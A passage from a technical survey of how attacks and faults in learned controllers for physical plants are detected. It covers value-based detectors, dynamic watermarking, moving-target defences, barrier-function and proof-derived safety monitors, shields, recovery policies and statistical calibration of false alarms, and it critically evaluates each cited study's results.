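The theorems describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. In the tank, it takes about 500 visits to the normal state, or 2,000 to the low state, before a healthy average is unlikely to cross the threshold by chance. The tank is in the low state only a sixth of the time, so 2,000 visits would take more than eight days. A monitor that waits for the averages to settle could miss an attack that empties the tank in an hour.

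The running average also reacts slowly to attacks that start late, because it still includes all the earlier clean visits. Rani and Franceschetti prove that a later attack eventually produces the same averages, but after 10,000 clean visits to the low state, the careless attacker could fake about 1,200 more before the alarm sounded. If the attacker is active for only a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the guarantee requires $\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$. It no longer covers the careless attacker at 60% activity, although with the errors in this example, the alarm would still sound down to about 11%. Averaging over a recent window would probably help, but the theorems don't cover it.

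The detector also misses false readings that leave the expected value unchanged. Suppose the tank had a third state, too high, with the same reward and value as too low. An attacker could report one in place of the other indefinitely without causing any drift. A dynamics model would reveal the difference because it predicts the level itself.

Another assumption is that the rewards follow the true reward function for whichever transition the controller is shown. They may be noisy, even with infinite variance, as long as the noise averages to zero. The proofs also assume that the plant doesn't change. A worn pump or a new pattern of demand would shift the averages too, and Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such changes to future work. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator could trigger alarms from its first day. The heating policy in Darmstadt, which cost more to run on the real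 plant than in simulation, might well have done so.

The method needs a finite list of states and commands, which is its most serious practical limitation. A policy that reads a continuous level or a camera image almost never sees exactly the same input twice, so the method has almost no repeated visits to average. Rani describes a version for linear plants with quadratic costs, but neural networks remain an open problem. A reliable bound on a neural network's error is also usually unknown. Rani and Franceschetti suggest estimating one by bootstrap methods, which repeat the estimate on resampled data.

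### A race to learn the plant

In these theorems, the attacker first listens to the system and counts how often each state follows each command. Among unbiased estimates, this one gives the smallest expected squared drift, and its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. In the tank, an attacker who has watched 100 departures from the normal level typically causes a drift of about 0.38 at that level. After 10,000 departures, the drift is about 0.04. The guarantee holds only if the controller's error is below a third of the drift, so that error must fall from about 0.13 to 0.013. The controller's error is also inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, so the controller needs 100 times as much data to keep the guarantee when the attacker listens 100 times as long.

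Rani and Franceschetti prove that the controller's required training time $t_a$ grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\; t_b ,$$

where $t_b$ is the attacker's listening time. The factor in front can be enormous. It is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$ and about 4 million at $\gamma = 0.99$, a setting for controllers that look far ahead. The formula may exaggerate this increase, because the derivation treats the size of the drift as independent of $\gamma$, although values and their differences usually grow with it.

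Freezing the policy at deployment stops the controller's value estimates from improving, while an attacker who can keep listening continues to learn. Encrypting the sensor and command channels would therefore help even if the attacker eventually broke in, because the attacker would have less time to listen.

The paper also claims that no detector could work with less than proportional training time. The proof doesn't establish this, because it starts from the information advantage condition, which is specific to this detector. Another detector might need less.

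Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a simulated random walk with 11 positions, three commands (left, stay and right) and the highest reward in the middle. When the controller had trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker for 1,000, the largest average rose above the threshold during an attack and stayed below it otherwise. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training times. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts. They give no false alarm rate for these trials. They also used a $\gamma$ of only 0.4, which makes the factor in the formula small.

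### An attack that no detector can find

A more general impossibility result appears in Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*. Suppose the plant is linear, with $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$ plus noise and $y_k = Cx_k$ plus noise, and the attacker adds $u^a_k$ to the commands. If the attacker knows the matrices, they can compute the effect of their own interference and subtract it from the readings:

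$$x^a_{k+1} = A x^a_k + B u^a_k, \qquad y^{\text{reported}}_k = y_k - C x^a_k .$$

The reported readings are then exactly what the plant would have produced without the attack. Any detector that receives only these readings and the original commands therefore raises alarms as often as it would if there were no attack. The value-based detector has the same limit, because an attacker with a perfect model makes $\Phi_{\min}$ zero.

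To detect such an attacker, the defender has to keep something hidden, such as a random signal in the commands or part of the plant's dynamics.

### Secret signals in the commands

Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to each command and checks whether the readings respond to it. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, developed a general theory of this for linear plants. In the simplest case, the actuator applies $u_k = g(y_k) + e_k$, where $g$ is the control law and $e_k$ is the secret signal, and the state follows $x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + w_k$ with natural noise $w_k$. Two tests then compare the reported readings with the expected variances:

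$$\begin{aligned} \operatorname{Var}\big(y_{k+1} - a y_k - b\,g(y_k) - b e_k\big) &= \sigma_w^2 , \\ \operatorname{Var}\big(y_{k+1} - a y_k - b\,g(y_k)\big) &= \sigma_w^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2 . \end{aligned}$$

Suppose noise changes the tank's level by about 0.2 cm a minute (a variance of 0.04 cm²), and small random changes to the valve opening have an effect of the same size.

| Reported readings | Variance with the watermark subtracted | Variance without subtracting it |
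|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Replayed from an earlier day | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Computed from a model, without noise | 0.04 | 0 |

The replay passes the test that ignores the watermark, because the recording contains a watermark of the usual strength. It fails the other test because that watermark is the wrong one. The computed readings fail the first test and pass the second, so the detector needs both.

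Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under suitable conditions, sensors that pass both tests can add only distortion with an average power of zero, even if all the sensors are malicious and cooperate. Because a short burst of false readings doesn't change this long-run average, they also derive tests with a bounded delay and a controlled false alarm rate. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, extend the tests to linear plants with several inputs and only partly measured states. In their simulations of autonomous vehicles, their tests distinguished a sensor attack from wind, which badly designed tests failed to do. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports that other researchers have demonstrated watermarking on a laboratory transport testbed and on a real autonomous vehicle.

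Watermarking works only if the attacker can't read the signal. A man in the middle who reads the final command and has a good model of the plant can compute the correct response, including the watermark's effect. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's scheme, the actuator adds the watermark locally, after the command has crossed the network.

The watermark also disturbs the plant. In a linear loop like the one above, a watermark as strong as the natural noise doubles the variance of the level around its target, which increases the typical error by 41%. *DynaMark* (2025), a paper on machine tools, explains that a stronger watermark improves detection but degrades control. It uses a second learned policy to adjust the strength during operation. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proposes adding the watermark only at chosen time steps.

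### Watermarks and learned policies

A defender can add a watermark to a learned policy's commands as easily as to any other controller's, because the signal is added to whatever command the policy issues. Checking the response is harder, because the variance tests use the model parameters $a$ and $b$. Without a model, the defender would at least have to measure how the readings normally respond to the signal.

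*Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Tang, Song and Gupta, 2025) applies watermarking to the same type of finite system that Rani and Franceschetti study. In an earlier version, *A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (2021), the controller usually follows the best policy, but with a small probability $\beta$ it picks its command from a random one. The attacker may know these probabilities but not the command actually chosen. The loss in control performance is roughly proportional to $\beta$. The detector checks the reported transitions against the plant's true transition probabilities, which a model-free controller does not have.

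Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, added a watermark to the commands of a neural controller that works from camera images. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaced the camera stream with an earlier recording. The controller stayed frozen, and a second policy set the strength of the watermark. A learned dynamics model predicted a compressed version of the next four images from the watermarked commands. The prediction errors then went into a cumulative test and a running estimate of the probability of an attack.

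The monitor detected the replay in all 30 attacked runs, although in one it had raised an alarm before the attack began. The median detection delay in the other 29 was 1.23 seconds. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, which is too many for regular use. When an alarm could stop the arm, the arm never came within 3 cm of the person. Without the stop, it came that close in 20 of 30 runs.

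Without a watermark, Parameshwaran and colleagues detected none of the 30 replays, which they take as support for using one. But their estimate of the attack probability compares two bell curves that differ only by the watermark's effect. With no watermark, the curves are identical and the estimate can't change, whatever the images contain. A plain test of the prediction errors might have detected some replays. The watermark's standard deviation could reach 0.3 on commands that range from −1 to 1, which is a substantial disturbance. They don't report how often the arm reached its target with and without the watermark.

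### Dynamics that keep changing

Weerakkody and Sinopoli's own defence is designed for an attacker who knows the plant and can read and alter every channel. It adds new states to the plant, with their own sensors, and keeps changing how these states depend on the original ones. The new states could come from an electrical circuit with variable resistors or from something the plant already produces, such as waste heat. At each step, a random number generator picks the settings that determine this dependence. The defender knows the generator's starting value, or seed, so it can reproduce the settings without sending them over the network.

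In a simplified version for the tank, a side sensor reports $c_k$ times the level plus an offset $d_k$, and both settings change every minute. Suppose the attacker has drained the tank to 30 cm while reporting 50 cm on the main sensor. With $c_k = 1.2$ and $d_k = 4$ cm, the true side reading is 40 cm, but the monitor calculates from the reported level that it should be 64 cm. The attacker can see the true side reading but can't work out two unknown settings from one number. If they assume an average $c_k$ of 1, they add 20 cm and report 60 cm, which leaves a residual of −4 cm. If the settings stayed fixed, the attacker could learn them after a few minutes.

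This defence needn't disturb the plant. The controller ignores the extra sensors, so its control performance stays the same, but the defender has to pay for additional hardware and protect the seed. For an existing plant, it may be hard to find a process that the defender can vary at will and that responds clearly enough to the states that matter.

Weerakkody and Sinopoli analyse a linear plant with a conventional controller, not a learned one. In principle, a learned policy wouldn't need retraining, because it never receives the new readings. Their detector uses a model of the whole plant, but the simplified check compares two reported readings using only the side sensor's settings. This check would work without a model of the tank because the defender built the relation between the readings and knows its equation in advance.

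## Can a monitor check safety instead of normality?

The tank policy that shuts its valve at a negative electricity price can drain the tank without raising an alarm, because it is behaving as it always would. To catch this, a monitor has to check whether the system is still in its safe set, the states from which some sequence of commands can prevent harm. This set depends on the plant and on what the operators count as harm, so it stays the same when engineers replace or retrain the policy. The heating policy in Darmstadt used its heat store in ways the old controller never had, but it would pass such a check as long as temperatures stayed within their limits.

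### A braking check for any policy

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the example of a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let $g$ be the gap between the cars, $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $b$ the strongest possible braking. Full braking uses up a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ before the gap stops closing, so the safe set is

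$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} .$$

Suppose the controller chooses an acceleration $a$ every $T$ seconds. A choice is safe if full braking would still be enough at the next decision:

$$g > vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} .$$

The first two terms are the part of the gap used up before the next decision, and the last is the stopping distance from then on. (The formula assumes that the gap is still closing at that point.) With $b = 5$ m/s², $T = 1$ s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the check gives these results:

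| Command for the next second | Gap needed | With a gap of 25 m | With a gap of 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 25.4 m | Fails | Fails |
| Hold speed | 20.0 m | Passes | Fails |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 13.4 m | Passes | Passes |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10.0 m | Passes | Passes |

The formula doesn't include the policy, so a PID law, a human driver and a neural network that would all hold speed at 15 m fail the same check for the same reason.

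The condition $g > v^2/(2b)$ is an inductive invariant, meaning that if it holds now and the command passes the check, it also holds at the next decision, and therefore at every later one. Full braking always passes, because it shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount. The weaker condition $g > 0$ is not inductive, because it holds when the gap is 1 m and closing at 10 m/s, but no command can preserve it. Invariants that software mines from a log of normal operation describe only what a controller has done so far, so permitted commands are not certain to preserve them.

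A barrier function expresses the same idea as a single number. For the car, it can be $h = g - v^2/(2b)$, the distance to spare. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, set three conditions. The function must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every harmful state. Wherever it is at least zero, it must also satisfy

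$$\frac{dh}{dt} + h \ge 0 ,$$

so it may fall towards zero but never fast enough to cross it. At a gap of 25 m, $h$ is 15. Holding speed lowers it by 10 per second, which the condition allows. At 15 m, $h$ is only 5, so holding speed violates the condition while the cars are still well apart.

### Monitors derived from proofs

Most plants are too complicated for a one-line formula, and engineers can easily make a mistake in a longer one. ModelPlex, a method that Teuber and colleagues build on, derives the check from a machine-checked proof. Engineers first write a control envelope, which describes every permitted command. For the car, the envelope always permits full braking, but it permits holding speed or choosing another acceleration only under certain conditions on the gap and speed. Engineers then prove that a car that follows the envelope never collides, however many control cycles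 it runs. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which covers both program steps and differential equations, and relies on an inductive invariant. ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that a monitor can evaluate for each command.

Teuber and colleagues apply the formula before deployment instead. If a network's output satisfies it for every input within the inductive invariant, the proof also holds when the network controls the car, with no time limit. This is hard to check because the formula contains terms such as $v^2$, while standard tools for verifying networks accept only linear constraints. Their software therefore splits the problem into linear pieces and uses exact reasoning where the approximation is too coarse. They proved that networks for avoiding aircraft collisions are safe in some scenarios, and mapped the regions where they fail in others.

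The proof may not hold if its model of the plant is wrong. In the example, the front car never brakes. If it brakes at 5 m/s² during the second in which the following car holds speed, the gap shrinks from 25 m to 12.5 m and the closing speed rises to 15 m/s. Stopping then takes 22.5 m, so the cars can collide even though the command passed the check.

### Shields with a backup controller

A shield replaces commands that fail a check, so it needs a safe command to put in their place. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) compares two types of shield on a quadcopter whose network controls its angle $\eta$ and rate of rotation $\omega$. A shield from an earlier method, VRL, predicts the next state with a model of the plant and evaluates a barrier function on it, here a fourth-degree polynomial. In VRL a positive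 result means danger, and the shield then issues $-0.12\eta - 0.97\omega$ instead of the network's command.

Shi and colleagues' own method, Aegis, produces a shorter program. It computes a backup command

$$\kappa = -0.48\,\eta - 1.29\,\omega$$

and uses it whenever the network's command differs from $\kappa$ by more than 0.59. At $\eta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.2$, for example, $\kappa$ is about −0.50. A command of 0 passes, while a command of 0.3 is too far away and the shield overrides it.

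Aegis builds the backup controller by fitting a linear model to the plant's responses and computing an LQR controller for that model. It then finds the starting states from which this controller always stays safe. On a pendulum that starts within 20° of vertical and must stay within 30°, the initial controller failed from one corner of the starting region, so Aegis adjusted its coefficients until every starting state was safe. A separate search chose the switching threshold to reduce both safety violations and unnecessary interventions.

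Shi and colleagues report that the resulting shields corrected every unsafe command in their tests. By comparison, VRL's shields took 2.2 times as long to run, used 3.9 times as much memory and intervened 1.5 times as often. However, the verification covers only the backup controller, and only on a linear approximation of the plant. The threshold comes from tuning, so no proof shows that a network is safe if its commands always stay just within 0.59 of the backup's. The test is also partly a check of normality, because it measures how far the network departs from a reference controller. A good policy that pursues its goal very differently would trigger it often.

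### Monitoring a learned barrier

If nobody can write down the plant's equations, engineers can train a barrier function as a second neural network alongside the policy. Training penalises violations of the three conditions at sampled states, so the conditions may not hold elsewhere. Yu and colleagues therefore monitor the policy and the barrier together. One monitor raises an alarm when the system enters a harmful state or breaks one of the barrier's conditions. A second monitor estimates how soon either could happen if the system accelerated towards it as hard as it physically can. The states that trigger alarms then become new training data for both networks.

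They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Before the repair, the drone was clear of harmful states 93.99% of the time, and the barrier satisfied its rate condition only 45% of the time. Retraining on states flagged by the simpler monitor raised these figures to 99.13% and 91%. Retraining only on harmful states the drone had reached raised the first figure to just 96.61%, so the barrier helped find useful training data.

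Even after repair, the barrier was non-negative 100.00% of the time, which should mean the drone was always safe, but the drone spent 0.87% of the time in harmful states. A monitor that relied on this barrier alone would have missed those collisions. Yu and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee about a repaired policy.

### Betting against a barrier

The conditions so far suit plants without randomness. With noise, a barrier may rise from one step to the next by chance, so a single rise proves little. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether it rises on average. Their barrier $B$ has the opposite orientation to the one for the car: it is never negative, and it is at least 1 everywhere outside a permitted region. Inside that region, it must satisfy the drift condition

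$$\mathbb{E}\,[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le B(x_k) .$$

If this condition holds, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most $B(x_0)$. A system that starts at $B = 0.05$ has at most a 5% chance of leaving. A barrier learned from data may fail the condition from the start, or may stop satisfying it after the plant changes.

The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the barrier will rise. Let $\delta_{t+1} = B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)$. The gambler's wealth is the evidence against the barrier:

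$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}), \qquad M_0 = 1 .$$

The monitor has to choose the stake $\lambda_t$ before it knows $\delta_{t+1}$. If the drift condition holds, the wealth cannot grow on average, however the monitor chooses the stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth $M_t$ reaches 20. This bound applies to the whole run, even though the monitor checks at every step. Unlike conformal calibration, it requires no held-out normal data.

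The stake depends on recent changes in the barrier:

$$\begin{aligned} \lambda_t &= \min\Big\{\max\Big(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},\,0\Big),\; 100,\; \frac{1}{B(x_t)}\Big\}, \\ S_t &= 0.92\,S_{t-1} + \delta_t, \qquad Q_t = 0.92\,Q_{t-1} + \delta_t^2 . \end{aligned}$$

The monitor bets nothing while the barrier has mostly been falling and bets more when it has been rising steadily. The limit $1/B(x_t)$ keeps the wealth from going negative, because the barrier can fall by at most its current value.

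A simplified version bets the full $1/B$ after a rise and nothing after a fall. The last column of the table shows a direct monitor that always bets $1/B$, which is equivalent to tracking $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$.

| Step | Barrier | Stake for this step | Evidence | Evidence, direct monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
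| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 33.3 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 11.1 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 3.7 | 20 | 1.50 |

The adaptive monitor raises an alarm at step 7. The direct monitor lost most of its money during the fall and has barely recovered it.

Because the stake is limited, the evidence can't grow by a larger factor than the barrier does while the barrier rises without a break. An unbroken rise from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the evidence by at most 10, so the system could leave the permitted region without triggering an alarm.

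Operators can also vary the threshold over a run of $K$ steps by setting it to $a^{K-t}/\alpha$ at step $t$. If $a$ is above 1, early alarms need stronger evidence, and the false alarm limit still holds. If $a$ is below 1, alarms come sooner, but the limit is weaker.

#### Tests in simulation

Cao and colleagues ran each of their small test systems 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, with $\alpha = 5\%$. On two systems with provably valid barriers and a constant threshold, the highest false alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. On two with invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states. The direct monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of them.

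Such an alarm indicates that the safety argument has failed, which may or may not mean danger. For one of the invalid barriers, a new disturbance had broken the drift condition. With a threshold that demanded stronger early evidence, 47% of runs triggered an alarm, but none of them left the permitted region.

The largest test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated robot arm with three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A run counted as harmful if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. To create faults, Cao and colleagues either rotated the arm's commands, sometimes adding a dead zone, or pushed the hand with a constant force. The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, but in only 19 when an alarm locked its brakes. The monitor added 0.43 milliseconds per step and raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault.

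In most of the 19 missed cases, the arm presumably moved too fast for the evidence to accumulate. Some faults drove it out of the box in under two seconds. The monitor also stopped many runs unnecessarily. Of the 137 faulty runs in which it raised alarms, at least 54 would have stayed inside the box. The team chose a low early threshold with $\alpha = 10\%$, for which the theory only limits false alarms to 27% of runs, and only if the barrier is valid. They trained each barrier on just 20 normal runs and some constructed unsafe states, so its validity is doubtful, and it may partly measure how familiar a state is.

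### Learning which images precede a failure

Vision-based controllers pose a further problem, because a monitor that receives only images has no direct measurement of the state. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore used a simulator to find out which images come before a failure. Their controller, TaxiNet, steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s, and it fails if the aircraft leaves the runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a simple control law converts these into a steering command.

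They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million states. For each state, a flight simulator rendered the camera image and TaxiNet computed its command. They then used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the runway's edges, to find every state from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds. They repeated this for 12 combinations of airport, time of day and cloud cover. They labelled 240,000 images as safe or dangerous according to the state they came from, and trained an image classifier on them.

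At a new time of day and at two new airports, the classifier flagged 90% to 97% of the dangerous images, with an overall accuracy of 90% to 98%. It learned that the controller mistakes certain runway markings for the centreline, and that a position near the edge is dangerous by day but not at night, when the runway lights help the controller.

Labels based on TaxiNet's estimation error would have been misleading. In some states the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large error, and in others a small error grew into a failure. This goes beyond Guérin's objection to OOD detection, because even the size of the network's error is a poor guide to failures of the whole system. Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks was also unreliable, because the networks sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

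The classifier often erred near the boundary between safe and dangerous states, where the images look almost identical, and it missed failures caused by yellow lines that were absent from its training runways. It also has to be specific to TaxiNet, because its labels describe where that controller fails. Engineers would have to recompute the labels after retraining the controller.

Each flagged image reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. In one test condition, this lowered the share of states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%, so most of the failures remained. This may be partly because the aircraft slowed so gradually. At the 25 images a second that Gupta and colleagues report, it would need 20 seconds of continuous alarms to stop.

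### What a safety check misses

A system can cause many kinds of harm without leaving the safe set. In the robot test, 97 faulty runs never left the box, but the arm completed its task in only 12 of them. A safety monitor that counts only leaving the box as harm would be working correctly if it raised no alarm in the other 85. Similarly, an intruder who makes a waterworks waste electricity or deliver less water might never bring a tank near its limits. Operators can add such losses to the definition of harm, but only if they anticipate them. A monitor of normal behaviour can detect some problems that nobody has anticipated.

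A safety check also depends on knowing the true state. If the car's real gap is 15 m but a spoofed sensor reports 25 m, the check allows the car to hold its speed. A second later, the real gap is 5 m and stopping takes 10 m, so a collision is unavoidable. Dash, Chan and colleagues' *ARMOR* (2025) makes this objection to shields and barrier functions for drones. Under GPS spoofing, each movement may look safe while the errors add up to a dangerous path. None of the tests above would have exposed this problem. Cao and colleagues' monitor, for example, read 134 true coordinates from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them with its sensors. A safety monitor therefore still needs a separate check on its readings, such as a plant relation.

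### After the alarm

The simplest response is an emergency stop. It suits a robot arm with brakes, although it leaves the task unfinished. It can be dangerous for a drone. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) points out that a drone that lands as soon as it detects an attack may come down in a hazardous place or in the attacker's hands.

A verified backup controller, like the ones in Aegis and VRL, keeps the system running. But its proof holds only if the sensor readings are accurate, so it helps against a bad policy but not a spoofed sensor.

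Other recovery methods estimate the true state or correct the commands, but they usually aim only to prevent a crash. In one of Dash and colleagues' experiments, a drone was circling at 30 m when an attack on its gyroscope began. An earlier recovery method prevented the crash but left the drone flying at 15 m, although its mission required at least 25 m. Under GPS spoofing, the same method let the drone cross a virtual fence.

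SpecGuard trains a recovery policy to respect these limits. Engineers write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. The reward measures how well the drone complies with each condition, so the policy can learn to turn away before it reaches an obstacle. In tests without an attack, the policy never broke the limits when trained with this reward, but broke them in over 25% of cases when the reward recorded only whether the drone had complied. During an attack, SpecGuard also reconstructs the drone's state from earlier data to reduce the influence of false readings.

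Dash and colleagues report that SpecGuard recovered vehicles in 92.1% of attacks and prevented violations of the mission's limits in 87.5%. Its success rate was twice that of earlier methods. On real vehicles, both figures were around 90%, and the extra computing load was at most 15.33%. These tests covered attacks on one sensor at a time. SpecGuard can control the vehicle all the time or take over after an alarm. The second option needed a quarter of the training time and recovered vehicles three times as fast, but it depends on the attack being detected.

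*ARMOR* removes this dependence by training the main policy to withstand false readings. In simulation, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state and information no real drone would have: which sensor is under attack, how wrong its readings are and for how long. The teacher compresses this into a short code, and the policy learns to fly using only the code. A "student" network then learns to produce the same code from the recent history of sensor readings. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same.

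Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR kept drones safer than conventional methods and also withstood types of attack absent from its training. Training took fewer resources than the usual approach of repeatedly generating new attacks against the policy. The student can correct only false readings that leave a trace in the recorded history, so it cannot defend against the undetectable attack in Weerakkody and Sinopoli's proof.

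## How are false alarms kept down, and how are these monitors tested?

Operators soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, and if an alarm triggers an automatic response such as an emergency stop, every false one disrupts operation. Statistical methods can limit how often a monitor raises false alarms, but only under assumptions that changing the control policy can easily break.

### From a rate to a number of alarms

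The rules that Feng and colleagues mined for SWaT had a false positive rate of 0.0003 under strict tuning and 0.0012 under loose tuning. At one reading per second, a plant produces 86,400 readings a day, so these rates mean about 26 and 104 seconds of false alarms a day.

The burden on an operator depends on how the false-alarm seconds cluster. Readings taken one second apart are usually similar, so a disturbance that breaks a rule will probably still break it a second later. The 104 seconds could be eight episodes of 13 seconds each, for example because a pump takes that long to reach its normal flow, or 104 separate one-second alarms. An operator responds to episodes, so an FPR per reading doesn't fully describe the workload.

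Even eight alarm episodes a day add up to about 2,900 a year. If a plant has one real attack a year and the detector catches it, only about one alarm in 2,900 is genuine.

Showing that false alarms are rare also takes a lot of clean data. If a detector runs for $n$ days without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is about $3/n$ per day. Showing that the rate is below one a week therefore takes about 21 days without a false alarm. SWaT's recording has only seven days of normal operation, and WADI's has 14.

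### Setting a threshold from normal data

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from held-out normal data. It doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Give each of $n$ normal runs one score, such as its largest residual.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, $\alpha$.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding $k$ up to a whole number.
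4. Raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds that value.

Suppose the largest residuals for the example tank on nine normal days were 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68 and 0.90 cm. For $\alpha = 20\%$, $k$ is 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest value, 0.68 cm. If the tenth day is also normal, its largest residual is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among all ten days. It exceeds 0.68 cm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 20%.

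This argument assumes that every order of the ten scores is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. It holds, for example, if the days are independent and conditions stay the same.

Low false alarm rates need many runs. With nine scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest score ($k = 10$). There is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 5% rate needs at least 19 scores from normal days, and a 0.03% rate needs at least 3,333 scores.

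The 20% is also an average over all the sets of nine days that the operator might have recorded. For any one set, the actual false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 48%. Recording more days narrows this range.

A single threshold for a whole run can be too crude if some stages are harder to predict than others. Domberg and Schildbach's simulated robot arm, for instance, had its largest prediction error during a normal pick-up. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models with a threshold that changes during the run. The monitor uses some held-out successful runs to calculate the average score at each time step, and the others to set how far above this average the threshold should be. If new runs resemble the held-out ones, the share of successful runs with any false alarm stays below $\alpha$. This condition may not hold when a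 robot starts an unfamiliar task, because no calibration data exist for it yet.

### Adding up evidence over time

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines conformal calibration with a test that accumulates evidence, and applies both to learned controllers. The method converts each new score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as large. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in normal operation, but many are small when the inputs become unfamiliar.

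An alarm at every small p-value would be oversensitive, so they multiply the evidence from successive p-values:

$$M_N = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon - 1} .$$

The number $\epsilon$ determines how strongly the test reacts to small p-values. Since nobody knows the best $\epsilon$ in advance, Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all values between 0 and 1.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, each p-value multiplies the evidence by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so p-values below 0.25 increase the evidence and those above 0.25 reduce it.

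| Step | p-value, normal run | Evidence | p-value, drifting sensor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 26.0 |

A test that raised an alarm only when a single p-value fell below 0.01 would miss the drifting sensor, but the accumulated evidence exceeds 20 at the fifth step.

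*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, called a martingale test, as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. As in Cao and colleagues' barrier monitor, a threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, but here the p-values must be independent and evenly spread. A 5% limit on each reading would instead allow over 4,000 false alarms a day.

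Cai and Koutsoukos tested their method on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning applied the brakes. The training images contained little or no rain. Heavier rain changed only the images, not the road's grip. In one episode it made the distance estimate wrong by almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

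Two ways of scoring images were tried. One used an autoencoder to generate several reconstructions of each image and calculated a p-value for each. The other used a network that maps normal images close to a central point, and it combined the p-values of the latest 5 to 20 images.

Depending on the settings, the monitors raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of 108 normal episodes and detected all 92 episodes with heavy rain, with an average detection delay of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. These are good results, but the example episodes last only about seven seconds, so 108 of them total less than 13 minutes of normal driving. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by a search, apparently on the same episodes, instead of deriving them from the theory.

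### How the guarantee fails

Readings from a physical system are rarely independent. In one normal episode, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, and because the sign stayed in view for several images, it lowered a series of p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that evidence from successive images would keep growing even on familiar roads, so they use a short window and treat the images within it as exchangeable.

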